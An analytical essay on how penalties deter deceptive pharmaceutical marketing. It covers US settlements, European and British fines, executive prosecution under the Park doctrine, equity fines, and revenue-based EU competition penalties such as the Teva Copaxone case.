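The researchers followed 25,471 new adult users in the records of a large private insurer between 2004 and 2011. In the states that joined the federal case, the rate of new off-label use fell by 1.8 per cent a month before the settlement and rose by 0.2 per cent a month after it. In the states that took no action, the rate fell by 1.0 per cent a month before and 1.4 per cent a month after. Off-label use fell faster after the separate state settlements, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since only 408 off-label users lived in those states.

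This design solves the problem of generic competition but has others. Lilly's settlement was national news, so doctors in states that took no action could also read about it. More importantly, the off-label promotion alleged by the government lasted only until 2005, more than three years before the settlement. If the promotion had already stopped, the settlement could hardly have reduced it. The study is therefore a much better test of whether doctors reacted to the news than of whether Lilly feared a penalty.

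Before the settlement, off-label use of Zyprexa was already falling by about 20 per cent a year in the states that joined the federal case, compared with about 8 per cent for approved uses. The investigation may have contributed to that decline, but Wang and colleagues could not compare the trends before and after it began in 2003 because the prescription data start in July 2004.

In *Relinquishment of Inappropriate Off-Label Uses*, the lawyer and economist Elissa Philip Gentry found that several False Claims Act settlements led, on average, to a significant fall in off-label use. In a closer study of one case, the size of the fall varied with who was paying for the drug, and doctors seemed to respond more to the lawsuit than to new scientific publications.

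The three results can all be true. An average over several drugs can show a fall even if one of them shows none, and doctors learn more from some settlements than from others. They may already have known about the accusations against Lilly by the time it settled.

Gentry also offers an explanation other than deterrence, arguing that lawsuits inform doctors about whether an off-label use is appropriate. If so, a settlement can protect patients even if the company would be willing to repeat the deception with another drug. It also costs the company future sales, which gives other companies a further reason to obey the law. But none of the three studies measured what representatives said to doctors, so they are better evidence about prescribing than about corporate behaviour.

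### Small fines in Sweden and Britain

Swedish and British data are a closer measure of company behaviour because they are direct counts of misleading promotion. Industry bodies in both countries impose charges so small that economic theory predicts little deterrence.

In Sweden, 247 of the 722 antidepressant advertisements in the country's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003 broke the industry's code, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*. The fines came to 0.009 per cent of antidepressant sales and added an average of 11 per cent to the cost of a misleading advertisement. A full colour page cost about €3,100 in 1997, so the average fine was about €340 per page. A misleading page was therefore more profitable than a compliant one if it brought in more than €340 of extra profit before the fine.

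The industry body raised its standard fine from €1,100 in 1994 to between €4,500 and €15,800, depending on the seriousness of the offence. The number of rulings against companies did not fall. But there were only 23 rulings against companies on these advertisements in ten years, too few to show a modest effect, and even the highest standard fine was trivial for a large drug company. The increase is therefore very weak evidence of what a fine of several hundred million euros would do.

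The rulings themselves had some effect. Companies often withdrew an advertisement within two or three weeks of the first ruling against it, although in three of the 23 cases they kept running it for between nine and 88 weeks. Many doctors saw the claims before they were withdrawn, because the typical ruling came 15 weeks after an advertisement first appeared.

Between 2004 and 2012 the number of rulings fell in both countries, but companies in Sweden were advertising less, and their advertising was no more honest. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* reports that the amount of promotional material submitted for checking in Sweden fell by 41 per cent while the number of rulings fell by only 23 per cent, so the number of rulings per item submitted rose by about 30 per cent. Across the two countries, 46 companies committed at least one serious breach and seven committed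 more than ten each.

British charges for off-label promotion were especially low. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, found 74 cases from 2003 to 2012, for which companies paid about £260,000 in total, or £3,500 per case. Of the 43 companies involved, 19 broke the rule more than once.

Six of the drugs were also the subject of American whistleblower cases about the same off-label use.

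| Drug | British charge | American settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Risperdal, for children | £2,500 | $2.2 billion, including other off-label uses |
| Aranesp, at unapproved doses | £2,500 | $762 million, including other drugs |
| Botox, for headache and other uses | £7,500 in two cases | $600 million |
| Advair (Seretide in Britain), for mild lung disease | £2,500 | $25 million for this use |

The British and American systems find different conduct. Rival companies made 57 per cent of the British complaints, mostly about advertisements and other printed material that anyone could see. The American cases came from insiders who described hidden campaigns. Nobody knows how many hidden campaigns there were in Britain, so the comparison cannot show which country's companies behaved better or whether the size of the penalties made a difference. The British record does show that companies will risk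 breaking a rule in public when the charge is £2,500.

### Companies that settled repeatedly

Large penalties in the United States have not prevented repeat cases. According to Abrams and Wolfe, Pfizer reached 15 federal settlements between 1991 and 2021, Novartis 12, and GSK and Bristol Myers Squibb nine each. Forty-one companies had more than one. These counts cover every kind of violation, including overcharging, not just deceptive marketing.

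The counts are not adjusted for company size. A company that sells a hundred drugs has many more chances to break the law than one that sells five. Mergers make this worse, because a buyer's count includes later settlements over conduct at the companies it bought. Suppose ten companies each settle once every 20 years. If they merge and nobody's behaviour changes, the new company will settle about 15 times in 31 years, which matches Pfizer's count.

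Some of Pfizer's record came from companies it bought. The Neurontin suit began four years before Pfizer acquired Warner-Lambert, and a later settlement concerned conduct at Wyeth. In 2025, after the period Abrams and Wolfe studied, Pfizer paid $59.7 million over alleged kickbacks at Biohaven, a migraine drug maker it had bought. Ryan and Schwendeman note in *2025 Significant Settlements* that the alleged payments took place before the purchase and that Pfizer ended the programmes involved afterwards.

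A better test is whether a company broke the law again after paying a penalty. Pfizer seems to have done so. Lyrica, one of the four drugs in its $2.3 billion settlement of 2009, went on sale only in September 2005, sixteen months after the Neurontin guilty plea, so almost all of the alleged promotion of Lyrica must have happened after that plea. Purdue is a clearer example because it admitted to crimes committed between 2007 and 2017, after an affiliate pleaded guilty over OxyContin in 2007.

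Pfizer and Purdue faced new charges over later conduct despite earlier penalties of $430 million and $634.5 million, respectively. The penalties may still have had some effect, since both companies might otherwise have done worse. These cases also don't show how many other companies decided to obey the law after reading about the penalties.

### Why cases fell after 2013

If fines had begun to work, the number of cases should eventually have fallen, as it did. Federal and state governments reached 203 settlements with drug makers from 2010 to 2013, 77 from 2014 to 2017 and 70 from 2018 to 2021. The real fall was probably a little larger, because Abrams and Wolfe did not count settlements below $1 million from before the middle of 2012.

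The timing is consistent with improved compliance. The median gap between misconduct and settlement in the kickback cases was about four years, so fewer settlements in 2014 may reflect violations that companies chose not to commit in about 2010. Lilly and Pfizer had agreed to their very large settlements in 2009.

But most of the fall probably has a different cause. Settlements for overcharging government health programmes rose from 16 in 2008 to 41 in 2013, then dropped to fewer than five a year. Abrams and Wolfe think a change in Medicaid's rules is a likely reason. The programmes used to base their payments on published wholesale prices, which were often inflated, but now base them on what pharmacies pay for drugs. This leaves much less room for that kind of fraud.

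The drop in overcharging cases could explain about nine-tenths of the fall in settlements. If these cases rose by the same number each year between 2008 and 2013, there were about 134 from 2010 to 2013. If they then dropped at once, there were fewer than 20 in the next four years. That is a fall of at least 114, compared with 126 for settlements of all kinds. The drop may have been slower, and some settlements involve more than one violation, so the true share could be much lower. Even so, the change in pricing rules probably reduced settlements more than any change in marketing did.

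The free-speech ruling in *Caronia*, decided in December 2012, may have made prosecutors more cautious about criminal charges over marketing. Federal criminal penalties had nearly disappeared by 2016 and 2017, according to Public Citizen's *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (2018). But free-speech rulings cannot explain the fall in pricing cases, which do not concern what representatives tell doctors.

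However, federal prosecutors said that *Caronia* would have little impact on their investigations (Pink Sheet, *Off-Label Prosecutions Hinge On Patient Benefit, Government Attorneys Say*). The legal scholar Joan Krause wrote in *Truth, Falsity, and Fraud* that the rulings had left civil settlements over off-label promotion "almost untouched".

The government also changed how it presented these cases. The law firm Skadden (2021) reports that the government has brought most promotion cases since 2015 as civil False Claims Act cases. Some settlements now emphasise kickbacks. In January 2017, for example, the drug maker Shire settled for $350 million over Dermagraft, a skin substitute for diabetic ulcers. A whistleblower had accused Shire of promoting the product for a different kind of ulcer, but the settlement papers mention off-label promotion only in passing, according to Skadden's *Recent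 Settlements Suggest Off-Label Cases* (2017). A count of off-label cases could therefore fall even if companies behaved the same way.

It is harder to judge whether companies became more law-abiding. According to a statement on Public Citizen's findings, quoted in Fortune (2016), drug companies were unlikely to have started obeying the law by choice, because earlier penalties had been too small to deter them. This argument is circular, because it assumes that the penalties did not work in order to reject evidence that they might have. Abrams and Wolfe are more careful in their later report, and accept that companies may have adapted to avoid charges over off-label promotion.

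The government may also have been enforcing the law less. One reason to think so is that many states had small legal budgets and were busy with opioid cases. Some had also passed laws, after pressure from industry, that restricted their use of outside lawyers.

Data on new whistleblower suits about drug marketing would help to separate the two explanations. Employees would have less to report if companies were behaving better, but suits might keep arriving while settlements fell if enforcement had weakened. The Justice Department's record count of new suits for fiscal 2025 covers all industries, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

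### Recoveries in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department's total for fiscal 2025, more than $6.8 billion, was also a record, but it is a poor guide to what drug companies paid. Nearly a quarter of it was the uncollected $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen. Mishra's (2026) *Pharma Hit With $755m in False Claims Act Recoveries* puts drug-related settlements at $755 million, including those with pharmacies and suppliers as well as manufacturers. Several of the year's prominent cases were against companies that don't make drugs. Health Capital Consultants' *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* lists cases against the pharmacy companies Walgreens and Omnicare, and against McKinsey, the consulting firm that advised Purdue on selling OxyContin.

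In September 2025 the department also dissolved the Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled both civil and criminal cases under the drug law. It has since split the branch's work between two divisions. Ryan and Schwendeman think it is too early to say whether this will change how the government pursues companies.

Two settlements in 2026 were small by the standards of 2012. Takeda's was $13.6 million, and Veloxis, which makes a drug for kidney transplant patients, agreed to pay more than $46 million. Veloxis admitted paying kickbacks to doctors and other health professionals from 2016 to 2023, starting about four years after GSK's guilty plea. Goodwin recounts that the kickbacks included resort stays, personal gifts and a steakhouse dinner that cost more than $663 a head.

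Veloxis's employees evidently knew the payments could cause trouble, because they falsified expense reports to hide them. They listed absent doctors as dinner guests, which lowered the apparent cost per guest, and recorded other meals with doctors as internal meetings. The Sunshine Act's reporting rules led them to conceal the kickbacks but did not stop the payments.

The settlement was about 2.3 times the $19.7 million it included in restitution to the federal government and the states. If Veloxis gained roughly as much as the programmes lost, a penalty of this size would deter a similar company only if the company thought its chance of having to pay was at least 43 per cent. That chance may be rising. Goodwin notes that investigators can now compare the payments companies report with doctors' prescribing records to find unusual relationships. They can also look for payments that seem to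 be missing, which may make falsified reports like Veloxis's riskier.

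## Penalties other than a fine on the company

Larger fines won't always prevent repeat offences like Pfizer's and Purdue's. The company may be unable to pay, judges may refuse to impose the fine, and the managers who chose to deceive may lose nothing. US law already lets the government stop paying for a company's products or prosecute its executives, but the government has rarely done either to a large drug maker. Reformers have also proposed making companies hand over shares or lose their protection from competition, instead of paying cash.

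### Exclusion

Exclusion from federal health programmes can cost a company far more than a fine. Suppose Tarvenol's maker has $20 billion of sales a year, and the programmes pay for 30 per cent of them. If it makes 80 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, a five-year exclusion would cost it $24 billion. Even a 5 per cent chance of exclusion would make the expected loss $1.2 billion, enough to deter a deception that earns $1 billion. But if the company puts the chance at one in 200, the expected loss is only $120 million.

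Large companies have good reason to think exclusion is unlikely, because it also hurts patients who need the drugs. Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 shows how far prosecutors will go to avoid it. Pfizer had promoted its painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had specifically refused to approve because of safety concerns. The charge was a felony, misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead, and the $1.195 billion fine was then the largest criminal fine in US history, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*.

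A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty in Pfizer's place, an arrangement that Griffin and Segal (2010) investigated for CNN in *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail*. *The Short Arm of the Law*, by mindbrane, quotes passages from CNN in which prosecutors said that excluding Pfizer from Medicare and Medicaid would most likely lead to its collapse, disrupting supplies to patients and putting employees who had no part in the fraud out of work. The government instead excluded the subsidiary, which had never sold a pill, so Pfizer could go on selling to the programmes.

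Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* calls the subsidiary the "great-great-grandson of the parent company" and says it was created on the day Pfizer and federal officials agreed that it would plead guilty. This was probably the earlier agreement that Pfizer announced in *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ*, under which the same subsidiary would plead guilty to offering a kickback to an outside vendor. If so, Pfizer used one shell company to take two convictions.

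Techdirt doubts that exclusion would have done lasting damage, since other companies would probably have taken over Pfizer's products. Even if they had, patients could have gone without some medicines in the meantime. Excluding only the drug involved would avoid that problem, but it would have cost Pfizer nothing in this case because the company had withdrawn Bextra in 2005.

The health department's inspector general, who decides on most exclusions, has since set out when to use the power. Epstein Becker Green's *OIG Issues New Guidance on Its Evaluation Process and Non-Binding Criteria* explains that the office reserves exclusion for those who pose the highest risk to the programmes, and often considers it unnecessary if a company signs a corporate integrity agreement.

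### Corporate integrity agreements

Unlike a fine, an integrity agreement requires a company to make specific changes to prevent further violations. Pfizer's 2009 agreement ran for five years and required annual reviews of its compliance programme, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer to Pay $2.3 Billion, Undergo Annual Reviews for Off-Label Promotion* (2009). Senior executives and board members had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to publish detailed disclosures on its website.

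The government made 652 of these agreements with health care organisations of all kinds between July 2005 and July 2017, or about 54 a year, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Corporate integrity agreements are difficult to enforce against a large drug maker. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* lists two sanctions: preset penalties for failing to meet certain obligations, and exclusion for a material breach. The preset penalties may matter to a nursing home operator, like one that paid them in November 2018, but they are trivial for Pfizer. Exclusion is the sanction that prosecutors tried hard to avoid in 2009.

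After the GSK settlement, the law professor Kevin Outterson pointed out in *Punishing health care fraud* (2012) that the duties in these agreements seem sensible but expire after five years and bind only the company that signed. Outterson suggested that legislators consider applying the same rules to the whole industry. In The Incidental Economist, Outterson also listed ways to make penalties deter, including prosecuting individuals, protecting whistleblowers better and recovering more of the unlawful gain.

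GSK's return to sales targets supports the case for industry-wide rules, because the company would not have been at a disadvantage in hiring if its rivals had also had to give up sales targets. But such rules would also restrict companies that have done nothing wrong. Recovering more of the gain from deceptive marketing would require an estimate of that gain, which is rarely available.

### Prosecuting executives

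Shareholders pay a company's fine, but a prison sentence punishes the manager personally. The drug law makes it unusually easy to convict senior managers. Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors can convict a company officer of a misdemeanour without proving that the officer intended the violation or took part in it. They need only show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

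The doctrine goes back to 1943, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that had repackaged and mislabelled drugs. Prosecutors had not shown that Dotterweich meant to break the law or was directly involved. The Court reasoned that Congress had placed the burden on the people best able to prevent the danger rather than on "the innocent public". It confirmed the rule in 1975 in the case of John Park, the chief executive of a food chain that had let rodents contaminate stored food. Officers have a defence if preventing the violation was "objectively impossible" (Skadden, 2018). Lawyers still disagree about whether the doctrine covers an officer who knew nothing of the violation, but most accept that it covers negligence.

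Prosecutors have seldom used the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or Park doctrine, against drug companies. For *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022) searched court records, press releases and legal publications for cases since 2000. They found 13 executives at six companies: three drug makers, two device makers and a pharmacy that mixed its own medicines. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Prison terms ranged from zero to nine months, fines and forfeitures ranged from zero to $19 million, and exclusions from federal programmes lasted up to 12 years. The search could miss cases that never reached a legal database and cases in which prosecutors used the threat of a Park charge to obtain some other plea.

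Of the 16 largest drug company settlements over violations of the drug law between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's in 2007 led to Park convictions. If a large deceptive campaign has a one-in-three chance of leading to a penalty, and one in 16 penalties leads to Park convictions, an executive's chance of conviction under the doctrine is about 2 per cent.

The three Purdue executives did not go to trial or prison, but they had to pay nearly $35 million, according to RAPS's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine Upheld*. The inspector general then moved to exclude them from federal programmes, which makes it very hard to work for a drug company. They challenged the exclusion in court. Witten, in *Pharmaceutical Industry Executives Face Enforcement Risks Under The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, reads the appeals court's 2012 decision as a warning that executives risk conviction and exclusion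 even if they took no personal part in the wrongdoing.

The longest sentences under the doctrine, between five and nine months, went to four executives of Synthes, a device maker that had tested a bone cement on patients without approval. Some of the patients died. According to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011), the executives had not admitted knowingly breaking the law, but the doctrine did not require such knowledge for guilt. The judges stressed, however, that the executives had known the test was illegal and dangerous.

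In *No Walk in the Park*, Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) object that a crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. They accept punishing a company that lacks proper controls, since it can act only through its staff. But they argue that prosecutors should not, just because they can, punish people who were "not involved in the misfeasance" and did not know about it.

This is a strong argument against imprisoning careful managers whose subordinates deceived them, but a weaker one against fining managers who should have noticed or banning them from the industry. If prosecutors must prove knowledge, senior managers are safer when they do not ask how sales targets are being met. The Park doctrine removes that advantage only if prosecutors use it against people who did not know about the wrongdoing. In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally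 involved, so in practice ignorance still offers a good deal of protection.

Daval and colleagues conclude from the industry's continuing violations that the threat of Park charges deters too little, if at all. Those violations are weak evidence for this, but a 2 per cent chance of a short sentence, or none, is unlikely to weigh much against a large bonus.

Where prosecutors can prove deliberate wrongdoing, they can seek much longer prison terms. Insys Therapeutics sold Subsys, a spray containing the opioid fentanyl, for severe pain in cancer patients. Its executives bribed doctors to prescribe the spray, largely through fees for sham educational talks, and misled insurers into paying for it. In 2019 a federal jury in Boston convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy. Two more executives had pleaded guilty and testified against Kapoor. In January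 2020 the judge sentenced him to five and a half years, more than seven times the longest Park sentence in the study. But prosecutors in this case had witnesses from the top of the company. In other cases they may find it much harder to trace a campaign to an executive who gave only hints.

### Withholding executives' share awards

Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, proposes a penalty for managers who probably tolerated a crime but whom prosecutors cannot convict. A court that places a convicted company on probation would bar the company from giving senior executives more than a modest amount of shares or options. At large American companies, equity makes up about 60 per cent of a chief executive's pay, so a chief executive who normally earns $15 million a year would lose up to $27 million over three years of probation.

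The penalty would fall on the whole senior team, so each member would have a reason to stop a reckless colleague. GSK's clawback was narrower because it applied only to executives directly linked to misconduct.

The main objection is that some of those who lose money will have done nothing wrong. Coffee replies that they are at least closer to the crime than the shareholders who pay a fine, and suggests that a court might have to find poor compliance, or some risk that managers had foreseen, before imposing the penalty. Executives might also leave for companies that can still pay them in shares. Coffee thinks most would stay because their skills are worth most to their present employer, but the best may be the most likely to go. The penalty would also miss managers who left before the conviction, a serious gap when cases take as long as GSK's did. Coffee does not expect the United States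 to adopt the idea soon.

### The equity fine

Coffee's older proposal, the equity fine, is for cases in which a cash fine large enough to deter would be more than the company can pay, or would force it to close plants and dismiss workers. The company would instead issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, which would gradually sell them to pay compensation.

In Coffee's example, a company worth $20 billion receives a $4 billion fine. Suppose it has $5 billion in cash and 100 million shares, each worth $200. To give the fund 20 per cent of the company, it must issue 25 million new shares, bringing the total to 125 million. Issuing only 20 million would give the fund 16.7 per cent, worth about $3.3 billion.

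| | Before the fine | After a $4 billion cash fine | After a $4 billion equity fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's cash | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of the company | $20 billion | $16 billion | $20 billion |
| Number of shares | 100 million | 100 million | 125 million |
| Value of each share | $200 | $160 | $160 |
| Original owners' shares | $20 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
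| Victims' fund's shares | None | None | $4 billion |

The original owners lose $4 billion either way, but after the equity fine the company still has all its cash to pay staff, suppliers and lenders. It could also pay a much larger fine in shares. A $10 billion cash fine would be twice the cash it holds, but it could issue another 100 million shares to the fund, which would then own half the company.

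An equity fine, which is paid in shares, raises the limit on what a company can pay to the full value of its shares, rather than the cash it can find. It doesn't remove the deterrence trap, and it would not have helped with Purdue, which was already bankrupt when it pleaded guilty.

If the company could have paid the same fine in cash, a fine paid in equity costs its owners no more and deters no better. Equity fines improve deterrence only when a court would otherwise have set the fine too low. Coffee's *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability* argues that this happens often. It puts the chance of detection for many white-collar crimes below 25 per cent, which calls for fines of more than four times the gain, and few judges would risk the bankruptcies and layoffs that such fines could cause.

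Shareholders who knew nothing of the crime would still bear the whole cost of an equity fine. Coffee answers that institutions such as pension and index funds now own more than 70 per cent of the shares in large companies and have the votes to replace the directors. But Coffee also says that these funds own shares in so many companies that they gain little from watching any one of them. A fund with a thousand other holdings may accept the loss, so it is far from certain that an equity fine would change how managers behave.

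No American court has the power to impose one. Scotland and Australia have studied the idea and drafted legislation, according to Coffee, but the United States has taken no step towards it.

### Loss of market exclusivity

In May 2012, six weeks before GSK pleaded guilty, the US Senate voted on an amendment by Senator Bernie Sanders that would have penalized companies by revoking drug exclusivity. The law grants a maker this exclusivity when the FDA approves a new drug, typically for five years if the active ingredient is new. Until it ends, the agency cannot approve cheaper copies that rely on the maker's trial data. The amendment would have applied to companies responsible for violating the drug law, the False Claims Act and certain other laws, according to the Congressional Record's *Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act* (2012).

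The Senate rejected the amendment by 88 votes to 9 (Senate Democrats, *Amendments to S. 3187, the FDA User Fees Bill*). It needed 60 votes to pass. Seven Democrats, one Republican and one independent voted for it, and 43 Democrats voted against it (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 109*).

The idea has a clear advantage over exclusion because patients would keep the drug and probably pay less for it. It would also take more from a company whose drug earns more. *Pharmaceutical Companies Must Be Held Fully Accountable for Defrauding the Government* (Almashat, 2012) supported the amendment on behalf of Public Citizen as a more effective way to curb fraud.

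However, the size of the penalty would depend mostly on timing. Tarvenol sells $1 billion a year at an 80 per cent margin, so if copies took four-fifths of its sales, the company would lose $640 million a year. It would lose $3.2 billion with five years of exclusivity left, but only $640 million with one year left. The larger loss is slightly more than the $3 billion needed to deter a $1 billion gain at one-in-three odds of punishment, but it would be far too large for a minor violation that earned $40 million.

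Most cases would probably be closer to the low figure. With the 3.8-year delay typical of the kickback cases, even a company that broke the law from the day of approval would have little more than a year left of a five-year exclusivity period. Almashat describes the amendment as covering exclusivity under the drug law, which is separate from patents, so a company with a valid patent could still have kept copies off the market. Some drugs, like Neurontin around the time of its settlement, have little or no protection left to lose.

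## Penalties set as a share of revenue

Like losing exclusivity, a penalty set as a percentage of sales takes more from a company that earns more, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much exclusivity a drug has left. European regulators have long tied competition fines to revenue and have fined drug companies under these rules for allegedly misleading claims about cheaper medicines.

### Ceiling, starting amount or automatic charge

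A law can cap fines at a share of revenue, such as 10 per cent of a year's worldwide sales, and let a regulator or judge choose any amount up to the cap. It can instead set the starting amount at a share of the affected product's sales and let the regulator raise or lower it. Or it can automatically fine every offender a fixed percentage of revenue.

Suppose a company misleads doctors about its drug Tarvenol for four years. The company has annual sales of $20 billion, including $1 billion from Tarvenol.

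| Use of revenue | Example | Result for Tarvenol's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | At most 10% of one year's total sales | Anything from nothing to $2 billion |
| Starting amount | 15% of yearly Tarvenol sales × 4 years | $600 million before adjustments |
| Automatic charge | 1% of one year's total sales | $200 million |

If the deception had lasted eight years, the starting amount would have doubled to $1.2 billion, while the ceiling and the automatic charge would have stayed the same.

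### How the EU sets competition fines

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, calculates competition fines from a starting amount, up to a ceiling. Its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) sets out the steps.

1. **Affected sales.** The Commission takes the company's sales of the product concerned, usually in the last full year of the violation.
2. **Percentage.** It applies up to 30 per cent, depending on how serious the violation was. For cartels, in which rivals secretly agree on prices or divide up markets, the figure is usually 15 to 20 per cent.
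3. **Duration.** It multiplies the result by the number of years the violation lasted.
4. **Entry fee.** For a cartel, it adds 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive.
5. **Adjustments.** It raises the fine for repeat offenders and ringleaders, and lowers it for companies that played a small part.
6. **Ceiling.** It reduces the fine, if necessary, to 10 per cent of the company's total turnover for a year. This limit applies to each violation separately.

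The Commission adopted this method in 2006. Its earlier guidelines used lump sums, according to *Rough justice?*, an analysis in the *Common Market Law Review*. The Commission found that the lump sums made fines too low for large companies, especially those in long-running cartels.

This method uses sales as a proxy for harm because the Commission considers them a good indicator of the damage a violation does. Some evidence supports the percentages for cartels. The Commission cites a review of selected cartels by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the median price increase was 15 to 20 per cent. A company that raises a price from €100 to €120 collects an extra €20 on every €120 of sales, or about 17 per cent. The starting amount therefore roughly equals the extra revenue, so it deters only if the cartel is almost certain to be caught or its customers also sue.

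No similar benchmark exists for deceptive drug marketing, but we can work out which deceptions the method would deter. If sales are steady, a fine of *s* per cent of yearly sales for each year of the violation equals *s* per cent of all sales during the violation. Let *p* again be the detection probability, *m* the profit on each extra dollar of sales and *e* the share of sales that the deception caused. The deception pays on average if

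*e* > *p* × *s* ÷ *m*

If a company has a one-in-three chance of being fined and an 80 per cent profit margin, a fine of 15 per cent of sales deters any deception that accounts for less than 6.25 per cent of sales. A fine of 30 per cent raises that threshold to 12.5 per cent. The average penalty in the American kickback cases gives a threshold of only 0.9 per cent, so even the lower European fine of 15 per cent would deter deceptions almost seven times as profitable.

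The 10 per cent ceiling can cancel much of this advantage for a company that depends on one drug. If all its sales come from that drug, a fine of 15 per cent a year reaches the ceiling after eight months, and further years of deception add nothing to the fine. Tarvenol's maker, which gets a twentieth of its sales from the drug, would reach the ceiling only after more than thirteen years.

The Commission also gives full immunity to the first cartel member to supply enough evidence for a case. This makes detection more likely, because each member has reason to confess before the others do. A drug company that deceives doctors on its own has no partner who might confess first, so authorities depend more on whistleblowers.

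### Ceilings in data protection and consumer law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, uses revenue only to cap fines. For the more serious violations, the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with revenue above €500 million. National regulators decide each fine within that limit, and even very large fines can be well below it. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion, about 1 per cent of the company's 2022 revenue.

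On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would let it investigate large-scale violations of consumer law itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). At present it can only coordinate national authorities. A companion proposal would ban manipulative online sales tactics, including false claims that a product is almost sold out. Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. They concern what companies tell consumers, so they would probably not apply to a sales representative who misleads a doctor.

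### The EU's medicines rule

Since 2007, EU rules specific to drug companies have allowed the Commission to fine a company up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover in the preceding year if it intentionally or negligently breaks certain duties attached to a drug's EU-wide authorisation. The Commission can add up to 2.5 per cent of average daily EU turnover for each day the violation continues. For a company with €10 billion of EU sales, the maximum would be a €500 million fine plus about €685,000 a day. GSK's plea agreement, by comparison, set a penalty of $20,000 for each day the company failed to meet a duty.

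The rule mainly covers duties towards regulators, such as reporting side effects, so it suits conduct like GSK's omission of Avandia data better than the promotion of Paxil to teenagers. When the rule was new, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2007) noted that it borrowed from the competition guidelines but gave much less guidance on the size of fines.

The only known case is against Roche, the Swiss drug maker. In 2012 British inspectors found serious shortcomings in how Roche monitored the safety of its medicines. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, opened an inquiry into 19 products that October, according to its *Infringement procedure against Roche*. Roche went to the English High Court, alleging that the inspectors had used a follow-up visit to gather evidence for the EU case.

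In December 2017, more than five years after the inquiry began, the Commission closed the case without a fine because it was satisfied with the steps Roche had taken to correct the problems, according to the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2017). This was the first case under the rule, so the rule produced no fines in its first ten years, and there do not appear to have been any since.

The threat of a fine may have encouraged Roche to fix its reporting, which helped patients more than a fine would have. But other companies would have learned from the case that they could correct their failings after an inspection and pay nothing. If companies expect that outcome, a maximum fine of 5 per cent of revenue deters them no more than a maximum of 1 per cent.

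### Teva and its rival's version of Copaxone

Competition law has produced larger penalties for misleading statements about medicines. On 31 October 2024 the European Commission fined Teva €462.6 million ($502 million) for protecting its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone from competition by a cheaper version made by the Dutch company Synthon. Teva's American kickback settlement also involved Copaxone.

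Regulators had approved Synthon's version as safe, effective and equivalent to Copaxone. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *European Commission Fines Teva €462.6 Million*, Teva nevertheless told doctors and the officials who set drug prices and reimbursement that differences in composition mattered, when they were clinically irrelevant. Teva also drew misleading conclusions from experience with other substances unrelated to Synthon's product. The regulators had already rejected these claims.

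The fine also covered misuse of the patent system. Teva filed a series of overlapping patents derived from earlier ones. When a rival challenged one, Teva withdrew it just before the European Patent Office could rule against it, so the rival had to start over by challenging the next.

It isn't possible to tell how much of the €462.6 million was for the misleading statements. The Commission counted every period when either practice was under way toward the length of the violation. According to dates listed by GJE, a firm of patent attorneys, the statements in Poland lasted from April 2016 to August 2017, but the patent practice began in February 2015 and its effects lasted until the end of 2022. The violation there therefore counted as nearly eight years long, although the misleading statements lasted only 16 months.

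The Commission called the fine proportionate and necessary for deterrence, according to EU Reporter. The fine was about 3 per cent of Teva's 2023 revenue of $15.8 billion, less than a third of the ceiling.

Whether the fine deters depends on how much Teva gained, which may have been a lot. Other versions of the drug could be 80 per cent cheaper, according to ABC News' *EU Commission fines Teva $500 million*. If Teva would have had to cut its price by that much to compete, each year of delay was worth up to 80 per cent of that year's affected sales, while the Commission's starting percentage can be no higher than 30. This is an extreme case, since Teva might have kept many patients at a smaller discount, and part of any delay may have had lawful causes. But it shows that a percentage suitable for a cartel can be far too low for conduct that keeps out a much cheaper rival.

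Teva has appealed, arguing that the Commission failed to show that any of Teva's communications contained "objectively misleading information" likely to discredit its competitors, and that the fine was disproportionate (*Action brought on 15 January 2025*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

### Avastin and Lucentis

In the American cases, companies exaggerated the benefits of off-label use, while Novartis and Roche allegedly exaggerated the risks of an off-label use that competed with an expensive approved drug.

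Doctors used the cancer drug Avastin off-label to treat age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Lucentis, a related drug approved for the disease, cost about 30 times as much. Roche's subsidiary Genentech developed both drugs, and Novartis sold Lucentis in Europe. Roche therefore had little reason to defend the use of Avastin in the eye.

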